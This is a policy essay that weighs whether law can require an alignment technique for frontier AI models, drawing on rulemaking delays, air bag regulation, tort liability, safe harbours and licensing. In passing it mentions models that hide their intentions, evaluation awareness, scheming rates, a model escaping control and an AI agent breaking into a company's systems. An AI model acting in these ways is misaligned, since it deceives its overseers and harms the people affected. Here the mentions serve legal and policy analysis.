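Estimates of how long a US federal rule takes depend on which rules are studied and when timing begins. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the congressional audit agency GAO, found an average of about four years across 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The sample was not representative. The consumer group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took an average of about 2.5 years from their first listing on the government's agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Safety and Health Magazine's *Public Citizen* reports that rules finished in 2016 had taken 3.8 years and that the workplace safety agency averaged 12.

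Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of only 13 months per rule and attributes the long delays to particular agencies rather than to the whole government. But the Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution office typically needed 2.5 years for a significant rule, and the workplace safety agency, whose rules almost always meet strong industry resistance, needed a decade. A rule about how to train frontier models would be technical and contested, so it would probably take years too.

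AI capability has grown much faster than that. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the recent doubling time at about four months. The average since 2019 was slower, about seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). If task length doubles every $d$ months, then over the $T$ months it takes to write a rule it grows by a factor of

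$$2^{T/d}.$$

| Time to write the rule | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months (median in the Cato Institute analysis) | 10 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 2.5 years (Public Citizen's average) | 181 times | 20 times |
| 4 years (average in the GAO sample) | 4,096 times | 116 times |

The larger figures are extrapolations, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Task length also measures what models can do, and an alignment technique may remain in use through many doublings in task length. For example, developers were still using versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback years after researchers published it for modern neural networks in 2017.

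The lifetime of a technique therefore matters more than the growth in capability. Suppose a better technique appears every $L$ months and the regulator needs $T$ months to put each one into the rule. The law names the best technique for a share of the time equal to

$$1-\frac{T}{L},$$

or never, if $T$ is longer than $L$. With a new technique every three years and a rule that takes 2.5 years, the law is current 17% of the time. If the regulator could act in three months, the share would be 92%. With a new technique every year and a rule that takes 2.5 years, the law would always be two or three techniques behind.

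### How a crash test made air bags dangerous

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began requiring automatic crash protection in new cars in the late 1980s. Carmakers could choose between air bags and automatic seat belts until Congress passed a law in 1991 that made air bags compulsory. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) explains that the agency's rule, Standard 208, was a performance standard. It limited the forces on dummies in crashes into a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, both with and without seat belts, but never specified how to design the air bag.

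DOT, the US transport department, later noted that the standard used only one type of dummy, which represented a man of average size. To cushion an unbelted man, a bag had to fill very quickly. Kahane (2006) writes in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that some designs therefore started with such high pressure that they could badly injure anyone within the first two or three inches of the bag's path.

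Protecting unbelted men made sense at first because only 14% of drivers wore a belt in 1983, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. By 1997 belt use had reached about 68% in state surveys, but carmakers still had to pass the unbelted test.

People sitting very close to the air bag were most at risk. Babies in rear-facing seats were always close to it, and unbelted children slid towards it when the driver braked. NHTSA confirmed the first death caused by an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. NTSB, the US accident investigation board, concluded in 1996 that the test did not represent the range of real crashes, partly because it left out people who were out of position. NHTSA's *Counts for Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* reports 296 confirmed deaths by the start of 2009, 191 of them children.

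In August 1996 the American carmakers' association asked for a gentler unbelted test, in which a sled carrying the car's interior slows down along a fixed curve. NHTSA proposed this option on 6 January 1997 and adopted it 72 days later. The association's first version was so gentle that a car could meet the existing limits without an air bag. Even under a tougher version, NHTSA found one vehicle that could meet them without an air bag, and only a new limit on neck injuries made the bag necessary.

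The correction worked better than the agency had predicted. Kahane compared cars certified under the new test with earlier ones over the same years, 1998 to 2003. Air bags killed children in low-speed crashes 83% less often in the newer cars, compared with a predicted drop of 44%. The agency had feared up to 16% more deaths among unbelted adults, but the risk to adults did not change significantly.

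The test was only one cause of the deaths. Carmakers could have complied with bags that had two levels of force or stayed closed in minor crashes, but the test made the forceful design the easy choice. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued at the time that the standard did not prohibit weaker bags. NHTSA replied that many vehicles with substantially weaker bags would fail the 30-mile-per-hour test.

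Air bags still saved far more people than they killed. Kahane estimates that they had saved 16,905 drivers, adult passengers and teenagers by the end of 2004, and counts 264 people killed by them by the end of 2005, roughly one for every 64 saved. But the early bags raised the overall risk of death for children under 13 in the front seat, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have missed this harm.

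Standard 208 shows that a performance standard can also go out of date, because a narrow test favours particular designs almost as strongly as a rule that names one. An AI law that tested only a model's answers in conversation might similarly push developers towards techniques that do little to align models acting on their own.

The case also shows that a regulator can add an option much faster than it can replace a requirement. NHTSA said that narrowing carmakers' choices would raise considerably more complex issues than giving them more flexibility. It announced its plan for a permanent replacement in November 1996 and issued the rule in May 2000. That rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), added test dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. The new requirements did not apply to every new vehicle until September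 2006.

### Legal ways to stay current

A law can require companies to follow a code that an outside body maintains, as US states do with ASME's boiler code. Federal regulations may refer only to a fixed edition, so a new edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. A reference to "the latest edition" avoids that delay but lets a private committee, which would probably include developers' employees, change the law. Some state courts have rejected such clauses as an unlawful delegation of legislative power.

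Neither version helps if nobody has written the code. Under the EU AI Act, authorities presume that a company complies if it follows official European standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Omnibus took effect and moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Agreed methods are even scarcer for aligning frontier models, which these duties don't cover, whereas ASME could draw on decades of boiler practice.

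**"State of the art" clauses.** A law can require the best technique available at the time without naming it. The wording never needs an update, but somebody has to decide what it means. Under the EU's industrial pollution law, expert groups describe the "best available techniques" for each industry, and the goal is to revise each description within eight years, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and leaves the details to codes and standards. If nobody specifies those details, developers can't be sure they comply, and a careless one can claim that its own method is the state of the art.

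**Approved equivalents.** Aviation regulators name a requirement but let a manufacturer meet it in another way that gives an equivalent level of safety. The regulator has to judge each application, which for AI would mean comparing two techniques. Suppose the required one leaves a model misbehaving in a share $p$ of test scenarios, and the regulator will accept a new one only if its rate is no more than $\delta$ higher. The number of scenarios needed for each technique is roughly

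$$n \approx \frac{6.2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

With the factor 6.2, an equally good technique has an 80% chance of approval, and one that is worse by exactly $\delta$ has a 5% chance. If $p$ is 0.4%, the rate that OpenAI's o3 reached after anti-scheming training, and $\delta$ is also 0.4 percentage points, each technique needs about 3,100 scenarios. Running that many costs little, but evaluation awareness could distort the comparison.

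**Airworthiness directives.** When the FAA finds a dangerous fault that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can order every operator to fix it by a deadline. Operators may propose another way to reach an acceptable level of safety. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the agency issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, but a second MAX crashed four months later. A regulator can act within days and still order the wrong remedy if it doesn't understand the fault.

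An expiry date, say two years after a rule takes effect, forces the regulator to justify the rule again to keep it. But the rule could lapse during a political dispute, or officials could keep renewing it out of habit. NHTSA introduced the gentler air bag test as a temporary measure in 1997, but the rule replacing it only began to apply in September 2003.

**Emergency rules.** US agencies can skip the usual public comment period if they have "good cause", for example when delay would endanger the public. They often issue an interim rule and invite comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 major interim rules published between January 2013 and January 2025 and found that agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Acting this quickly can mean less analysis, and agencies reported economic effects for only 66% of all the fast-tracked rules in the review. A regulator could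 use this power to suspend a technique that was found to teach models to hide their intentions. The power would be poorly suited to a technique that was slowly becoming obsolete, because a court might doubt that there was an emergency.

**Regulatory markets.** *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger change. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed. The regulators could change a required technique without waiting for a federal rule, and could pay experts more than a government can. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists this approach as one option for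 testing frontier models.

The proposal depends on measurable results, so it has the same weakness as a performance standard. It also recreates the problem of Gujarat's pollution auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. In a market of five equally sized frontier developers, a private regulator serving two would lose half its income if one left for a more lenient competitor. The government could assign developers to regulators at random, but that would remove most of the competition that is supposed to improve the methods.

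### Experts and courts

All these devices need someone in government who understands the techniques. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, identify the lack of technical consensus on standards and the limits of government institutions as obstacles common to the main proposals for regulating AI. Governments have few such people so far. In 2025 the European Commission said that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it has no power to regulate developers.

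Judging equivalents might not take many more people. Suppose five developers each apply to use three new techniques a year, and each application takes four specialists eight weeks to review. That is 480 person-weeks of work a year, enough for about 11 full-time specialists. A government can afford 11 salaries, but few people are qualified, and developers can offer them far more. If the government hired only four, each year's applications would take almost three years to review, and the queue would keep growing.

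The US Supreme Court has also made updating riskier. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress required "adequate alignment training" and an agency later decided that this included a new method, a developer could sue, and the judge would decide independently what the words meant. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, so a mandate should state that the agency may add, suspend and replace techniques, and specify what evidence it needs to do so.

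An agency also needs evidence to remove an outdated requirement. NHTSA scrapped its automatic-protection rule in 1981, before it took effect, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly justified the decision. The ruling helped bring air bags into American cars. The same principle would stop an agency from dropping a required alignment technique just because developers complained, but it would also slow the removal of one that no longer worked.

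### Whether pace rules out a mandate

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how AI risks would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the most serious dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei now wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe models, but his proposal still doesn't require a training method. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock likewise advise governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while they build strong institutions, and to put key definitions somewhere officials can update more quickly than a statute.

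A critic can add that allowing approved equivalents doesn't remove the bias towards the named technique. A developer that uses the named technique knows it complies with the law, while getting an alternative approved takes time and may fail. Developers might therefore keep an inferior method for years, as carmakers kept forceful air bags even though they had other lawful options.

Supporters of a mandate can answer that setting a default technique and approving equivalents would avoid most of the delay. The regulator would rarely need to replace the whole rule because it could add options, as NHTSA did in 72 days. If each approval took three months and a better technique appeared every three years, developers could lawfully use the best one 92% of the time.

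The supporters have the better argument, provided that the regulator can tell whether a new technique is as good as the old one. The pace of technical change is a decisive objection to writing a technique into a statute that only Congress can amend, but a much weaker one to a default that an agency maintains. Such a rule would still favor the default technique, which is a reason to keep approvals of new ones quick and cheap.

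If the default technique stops working, the regulator needs a power like an airworthiness directive to suspend it for every developer at once. Allowing equivalents isn't enough, because a developer content with the default has no reason to apply to use anything else. An expiry date would also make the regulator retest the default on current models. If the technique fails the retest and nobody has a better one, the duty to use it should end, and developers should go back to justifying their own methods under the process rules.

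## Liability as an indirect mandate

Courts can in effect make an alignment technique compulsory even if no law names it. If a court makes one developer pay for harm that the technique would have prevented, other developers have a financial reason to use it. A liability standard also needs no updating, because the court considers which precautions were reasonable when the developer acted.

Tort law lets people sue for wrongful harm. Many tort claims allege negligence, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused harm as a result. The claimant does not need a contract with the defendant, so a company could sue the developer of an AI agent that broke into its systems.

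### Hand's test

Learned Hand, a US federal appeals judge, expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a New York pier, and one drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo of flour.

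Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ of an accident, the size $L$ of the resulting loss and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL.$$

He put no numbers into the formula. He held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, left open whether the same applied at night, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

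For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, $P$ is the size of the reduction. For the sample technique, $B$ is $500 million and $PL$ is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent. If the true reduction were less than half as large, omitting it would be reasonable. In a lawsuit, each side would hire experts to argue about the size of the reduction, and a jury with no training in the subject would decide between them.

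### When a whole industry omits a precaution

A developer might argue in its defence that no other developer uses the technique either. Hand had rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the tugs had no working radios. The owner had not supplied any, and tug owners did not generally do so. Hand still held the owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

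The radios were cheap, and the claimants had good evidence that having them would have made a difference. According to Casebriefs, four other tugs on the same route had reliable radios and avoided the storm. The closest equivalent in AI would be evidence that a rival's similar model, trained with the technique, behaved well in the situation where the defendant's model did not.

The Supreme Court of Washington State went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, and her eye doctors had not tested the pressure in her eyes until she was 32. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

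This decision is less convincing than *The T.J. Hooper*. At an assumed $10 a test, finding one case would cost $250,000. That could still be worth paying to save someone's sight, but it also depends on how often treatment works and how many healthy patients get false alarms. The court did not work through those questions. The state legislature responded in 1975 with a law meant to restore the profession's own standard, and courts elsewhere have mostly continued to defer to medical custom. A developer therefore risks liability if it omits a precaution because its rivals do, although claimants can't count on other courts to override custom as Washington's did.

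Custom helps a claimant more once some companies have adopted a precaution. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters*, a tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door shattered in 1976. Landlords in New York had commonly used safety glass for new shower doors since at least 1965. The state's highest court held that this custom didn't have to be universal for a jury to treat it as evidence of negligence, and that the jury could also consider that safety glass was inexpensive and easy to get.

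A 2024 RAND primer on US tort liability for large-scale AI damages applies similar reasoning. It finds that developers already face considerable exposure under existing law, and that falling short of the industry's leading safety practices increases it. On that view, failing to take a cheap precaution would be the easiest omission to attack in court. Checks that keep a model's reasoning away from graders may cost as little as $20,000, and OpenAI has publicly recommended that other developers avoid grading that reasoning, so a developer that never checked would struggle to explain why.

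### Treating a model as a product

A claimant can also sue the maker of a defective product. For a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, the maker is strictly liable, meaning it pays however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the American Law Institute's guidance to judges on design defects moved in the 1990s to weighing risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Under that guidance, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

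A model trained with the sample technique is an obvious alternative design. Paired training runs on small models, like those of Tice and colleagues, would be better evidence than a claimant usually has about a car or a ladder. The developer would reply that results from small models are weak evidence about frontier models, and would also compare the models' usefulness. An alternative that lost 9 points of reasoning accuracy might count as reasonable, but one that lost 39 probably would not.

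More basically, US courts have often declined to treat software as a product. As Hyperdimensional notes, most tort liability concerns physical harm, and software companies disclaim responsibility in the contracts that users accept. Those contracts don't bind bystanders, who are the most likely to be harmed by a model that escapes control, but a bystander who loses only money or data may find it hard to bring a product claim.

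### Why the threat may not move a developer

Even if every court applied Hand's test correctly, the developer in the sample case might prefer to risk a lawsuit, mainly because it has only $50 billion to lose and the claimants may be unable to prove causation.

In a negligence case, the claimant usually has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the technique lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, it would prevent only one disaster in ten. Without more specific evidence, a claimant would lose every time, even though omitting the technique was negligent. Statistics alone would be enough only if the technique more than halved the risk, for example from 0.15% to 0.05%. Some US states award damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm, mostly in medical cases. Under that rule, the claimant in the first example could recover a tenth of the loss.

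The table shows how much expected liability the developer would avoid by spending $500 million on the technique.

| Legal rule | Risk falls from 1% to 0.9% | Risk falls from 0.15% to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence with ordinary proof of causation | $0 | $75 million |
| Negligence with damages for a lost chance | $500 million | $75 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $50 million |

Negligence can have a stronger effect than strict liability because a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable even for disasters the technique fails to prevent. But the threatened liability at most equals the cost of the technique, and only under a rule that few courts would apply. Under ordinary proof of causation, the avoided liability cannot exceed $100 million, which is 0.2% of $50 billion.

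Better records could change the outcome of particular cases. If logs showed that a model had hidden its plans in the way the technique prevents, the claimant would not have to rely on evidence of the technique's average effect. But the developer holds those logs, and it has less reason to keep them if they might help someone sue it.

The sample developer may also be poorer than a real one. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion. Owners with $500 billion at stake would break even on the sample technique under strict liability. However, a court cannot collect a valuation, which would collapse after a disaster. The same opinion piece cites at least $518 billion of computing commitments, about 80% of them non-cancellable, so suppliers might compete with victims for the remaining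 assets.

Delay further weakens the threat of liability. Hand's two rulings came three years and more than four years after the accidents, and *Trimarco* took almost six years to reach a ruling that ordered a new trial. If a developer discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $50 billion payment six years away is equivalent to about $28 billion today. By the time of a judgment, the company would have replaced the model many times, and the executives who skipped the technique might have left.

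Most cases also end in dismissal or settlement, as the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A settlement compensates the victim but doesn't establish which technique other developers have to use. After a disaster that destroyed governments or killed most people, no court would be left to hear a claim. Common Dreams makes this point about every tool of compensation, since they all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards.

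### Proposals to strengthen liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money and courts could still enforce the judgment. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

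On the sample figures, let $\Delta P$ be the technique's reduction in the chance of catastrophe, $L$ the loss, $A$ the developer's assets and $q$ the extra chance of a near miss if the developer omits the technique. An award of

$$D = \frac{\Delta P\,(L-A)}{q}$$

for each near miss would make up for everything the developer could never pay after the catastrophe. The top of the fraction is $950 million. If omitting the technique adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a near miss, the award is $9.5 billion. The developer can afford that, and facing it would make the $500 million technique a bargain. If the omission adds only half a point, the formula asks for $190 billion. Taking the developer's entire $50 billion would then add just $250 million to its expected costs, which is too little.

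Weil's proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes and have the same causes. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that serious incidents do happen before any catastrophe, but a jury would have to estimate how close that incident came to a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $20 million of damage, an award of nine times that would be $180 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would have an expected cost to the developer of only $18 million. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which regulators need to hear about.

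Weil would also have courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability. A claimant would then not have to prove that any particular technique was worth its cost. The developer would choose its own precautions and could use the $40 million alternative to the sample technique. But strict liability does not solve the problem of limited assets, so it gives the sample developer a financial incentive of only $50 million to adopt the technique, as the table shows.

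Compulsory insurance can cover losses beyond a developer's own assets. If a developer had to insure itself against the full $1 trillion loss, an insurer that understood the risk would charge about $1 billion less for a model trained with the technique, so the developer would use it. On the sample figures, the developer would need $450 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion for the technique to be worthwhile. US nuclear operators, which have had compulsory cover since 1957, can draw on only about $16 billion for one accident. With that much cover, the insurer's discount for the technique would be $16 million.

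An insurer could still inspect developers and insist on cheap precautions, as Hartford did with boilers. But Ball warns that insurance can become hard to get when insurers can't judge a risk. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable for vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and local governments, and some couldn't get it at all. If the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, developers would have to stop work. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but a legislature should choose a pause openly.

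### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard, so a standard that included the sample technique would reward developers for using it.

In Ball's version, a government commission licenses private bodies that write safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that opts in and earns a certificate is protected from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission finds a private body negligent, it can cancel the body's licence, and every developer the body certified then loses its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

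Ball gives several arguments for protecting developers. A telephone company does not pay when a caller commits fraud, and he thinks AI will similarly underlie most economic activity. Almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of a machine that can think, so liability for foreseeable misuse would make developers responsible for much of what goes wrong in society. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whoever was at fault. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half of the compensation reaches the victims.

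Anthropic's Dario Amodei took the opposite position on compliance in November 2026, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. He also rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, likewise describes his proposed safety rules as an addition to existing liability. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would preserve the states' common law on liability.

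The two men disagree more about misuse than about alignment. Ball would keep developers liable when a model they use internally escapes and harms outsiders. His safe harbour also wouldn't clearly cover an agent that breaks into a company while doing an innocent job for a customer, because the customer has not misused it. The disagreement matters most when a criminal asks a model for help, and an alignment technique may or may not stop the model from giving it.

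A safe harbour can also be a weak incentive, for the same reasons as liability. A developer that expects to pay $50 million after a disaster won't spend $500 million to avoid it. Certification would attract developers mainly as protection against frequent, smaller claims, and the standards might focus on those. Ball partly allows for this by suggesting that the protection could weaken or end for incidents above a threshold, such as $500 million in damage.

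For alignment, Amodei's position is better. A complete shield would remove one of the few penalties for token compliance, since a developer that used the cheapest invented documents would be as safe in court as one that used good ones. But it would be unfair to order a developer to use one technique and then hold it negligent for not using another. A narrow rule could prevent that by protecting the choice of the required technique while leaving the developer liable for applying it badly, ignoring warnings or undoing its effect. Congress would have to spell this out because many states, as Ball notes, already give a defence to companies that complied with federal standards.

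A mandate would help claimants when a developer broke it. In most states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or at least as evidence of it, if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The claimant could then skip the argument over $B$, $P$ and $L$ but would still have to prove causation. A mandate that covered only newly trained models would give little help to someone harmed by an older one. In *Trimarco*, the court ruled that the jury should not have heard about New York's safety glass law, in force since 1973, because it applied only to new installations.

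### The law in early December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software and AI systems, and makes the producer strictly liable for damage caused by a defect. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the producer refuses or has broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If an EU law required an alignment technique, a developer that skipped it would therefore be much easier to sue.

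Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A company like Hugging Face couldn't claim. Producers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. A developer could easily argue that no test available at the time would have exposed a concealed goal.

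A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered negligence claims. It would have let courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output, which would be the hardest thing for a claimant to prove. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs negligence claims.

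In the United States, courts are still deciding whether ordinary product law applies to AI chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over a chatbot app used by a 14-year-old who later killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought design-defect and negligence claims against OpenAI after their son's suicide. Both cases concern a chatbot's conversations with a vulnerable user, which is a problem closer to sycophancy than to a model escaping control.

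California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the subject, but the state seeks court orders and civil penalties, and a victim would bring a different kind of claim. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) also mentions a suit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. Such an order would come before a disaster, so the developer's limited assets wouldn't matter. But the claimants would have to convince a judge that the harm was likely and imminent enough to justify stopping an industry.

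Several bills in Congress would make suing easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

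## Permission beforehand or penalties afterwards

A government that requires an alignment technique can act before anything goes wrong, whereas a lawsuit can only begin afterwards. The government has four main tools for enforcing the requirement. Under licensing, a developer needs the regulator's permission before it trains, uses or releases a model. Under a notification rule, the developer tells the regulator its plans and may go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. Under a power to halt, the developer may proceed without asking, but the regulator can order it to stop. The fourth tool is a penalty for developers that have already broken the rule or caused harm.

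| Tool | Who must act first | Who bears the burden of proof | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer applies | The developer shows that it used the technique properly | The model stays on hold |
| Notification | The developer files a notice | The regulator gives grounds for objecting | The developer goes ahead after a set time |
| Power to halt | The regulator issues an order | The regulator shows the danger or the breach | The developer carries on |
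| After-the-fact penalty | The regulator or a victim goes to court | The regulator or victim proves the breach or the harm | The developer keeps what it saved |

The last column matters most when the regulator has too few experts. If an agency had a three-year backlog, licensing would stop the whole industry, whereas having only a power to halt would let a developer that had skipped the technique continue for years.

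### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating them in advance. He named four considerations that determine which works better.

1. **Who knows more about the risk.** If the people running an activity understand it better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose their own precautions. Frontier developers do know more about their own models. But a mandate assumes a technique that is already known to work, and a regulator that receives every company's incident reports may know more about its record than any one developer. This consideration favours liability for experimental methods and regulation for a proven one.
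2. **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it. The sample developer can lose at most 5% of a $1 trillion loss, so this clearly favours acting in advance.
3. **The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. If the sample developer expected to escape half of all claims, its $50 million incentive to use the technique under strict liability would fall to $25 million.
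4. **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money only when somebody sues, whereas a regulator has to examine safe models too. With thousands of developers this could be a strong argument for liability. With only a few, it is weak. Three reviews a year at $10 million each would cost $30 million per developer, compared with the technique's net benefit of $500 million.

Shavell concluded that a complete solution should combine liability and regulation. For a known alignment technique, three of his four considerations favour rules in advance. The fourth, administrative cost, is only a weak argument for liability when there are so few developers.

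But a regulator could set a rule in advance without requiring permission, by fining any developer that skips the technique. The sample developer can afford such a fine, and nobody has to prove that the omission caused a disaster. If the regulator discovers half of all omissions, a fine of more than $900 million would, on average, outweigh the $450 million that the developer saves. Requiring permission is worth the extra trouble mainly when an omission could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers it.

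### What drug and reactor licences buy and cost

US drug law moved from notification to licensing after a near disaster. Under an act of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing its safety data unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug.

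Kelsey's refusal did not stop the company from giving thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients while the application was pending. Some of those patients had children with birth defects. Today a company must file its plans with the FDA and wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA can block the trial during that time. So American law now uses notification before trials and licensing before sale.

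One of the two kinds of error a licensing system can make is to approve something unsafe. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The other error is to delay something safe, which harms people who never learn that a treatment could have helped them. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe. Some delay comes from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up its reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that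 companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. An AI regulator could also reduce delay by hiring enough reviewers, without lowering its standards.

Both errors have also occurred in nuclear licensing. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a licence and had been in commercial service for three months. The government then required evacuation plans around nuclear plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island had already been under construction for years, but the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without entering commercial service.

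The Shoreham nuclear plant needed one licence for construction and another for operation, so it could be refused permission to operate after it had been built. In 1989 the regulator introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction starts. A regulator that first examined an AI model at release would face the same problem, because the developer would already have paid for training and officials would be under pressure to approve the model.

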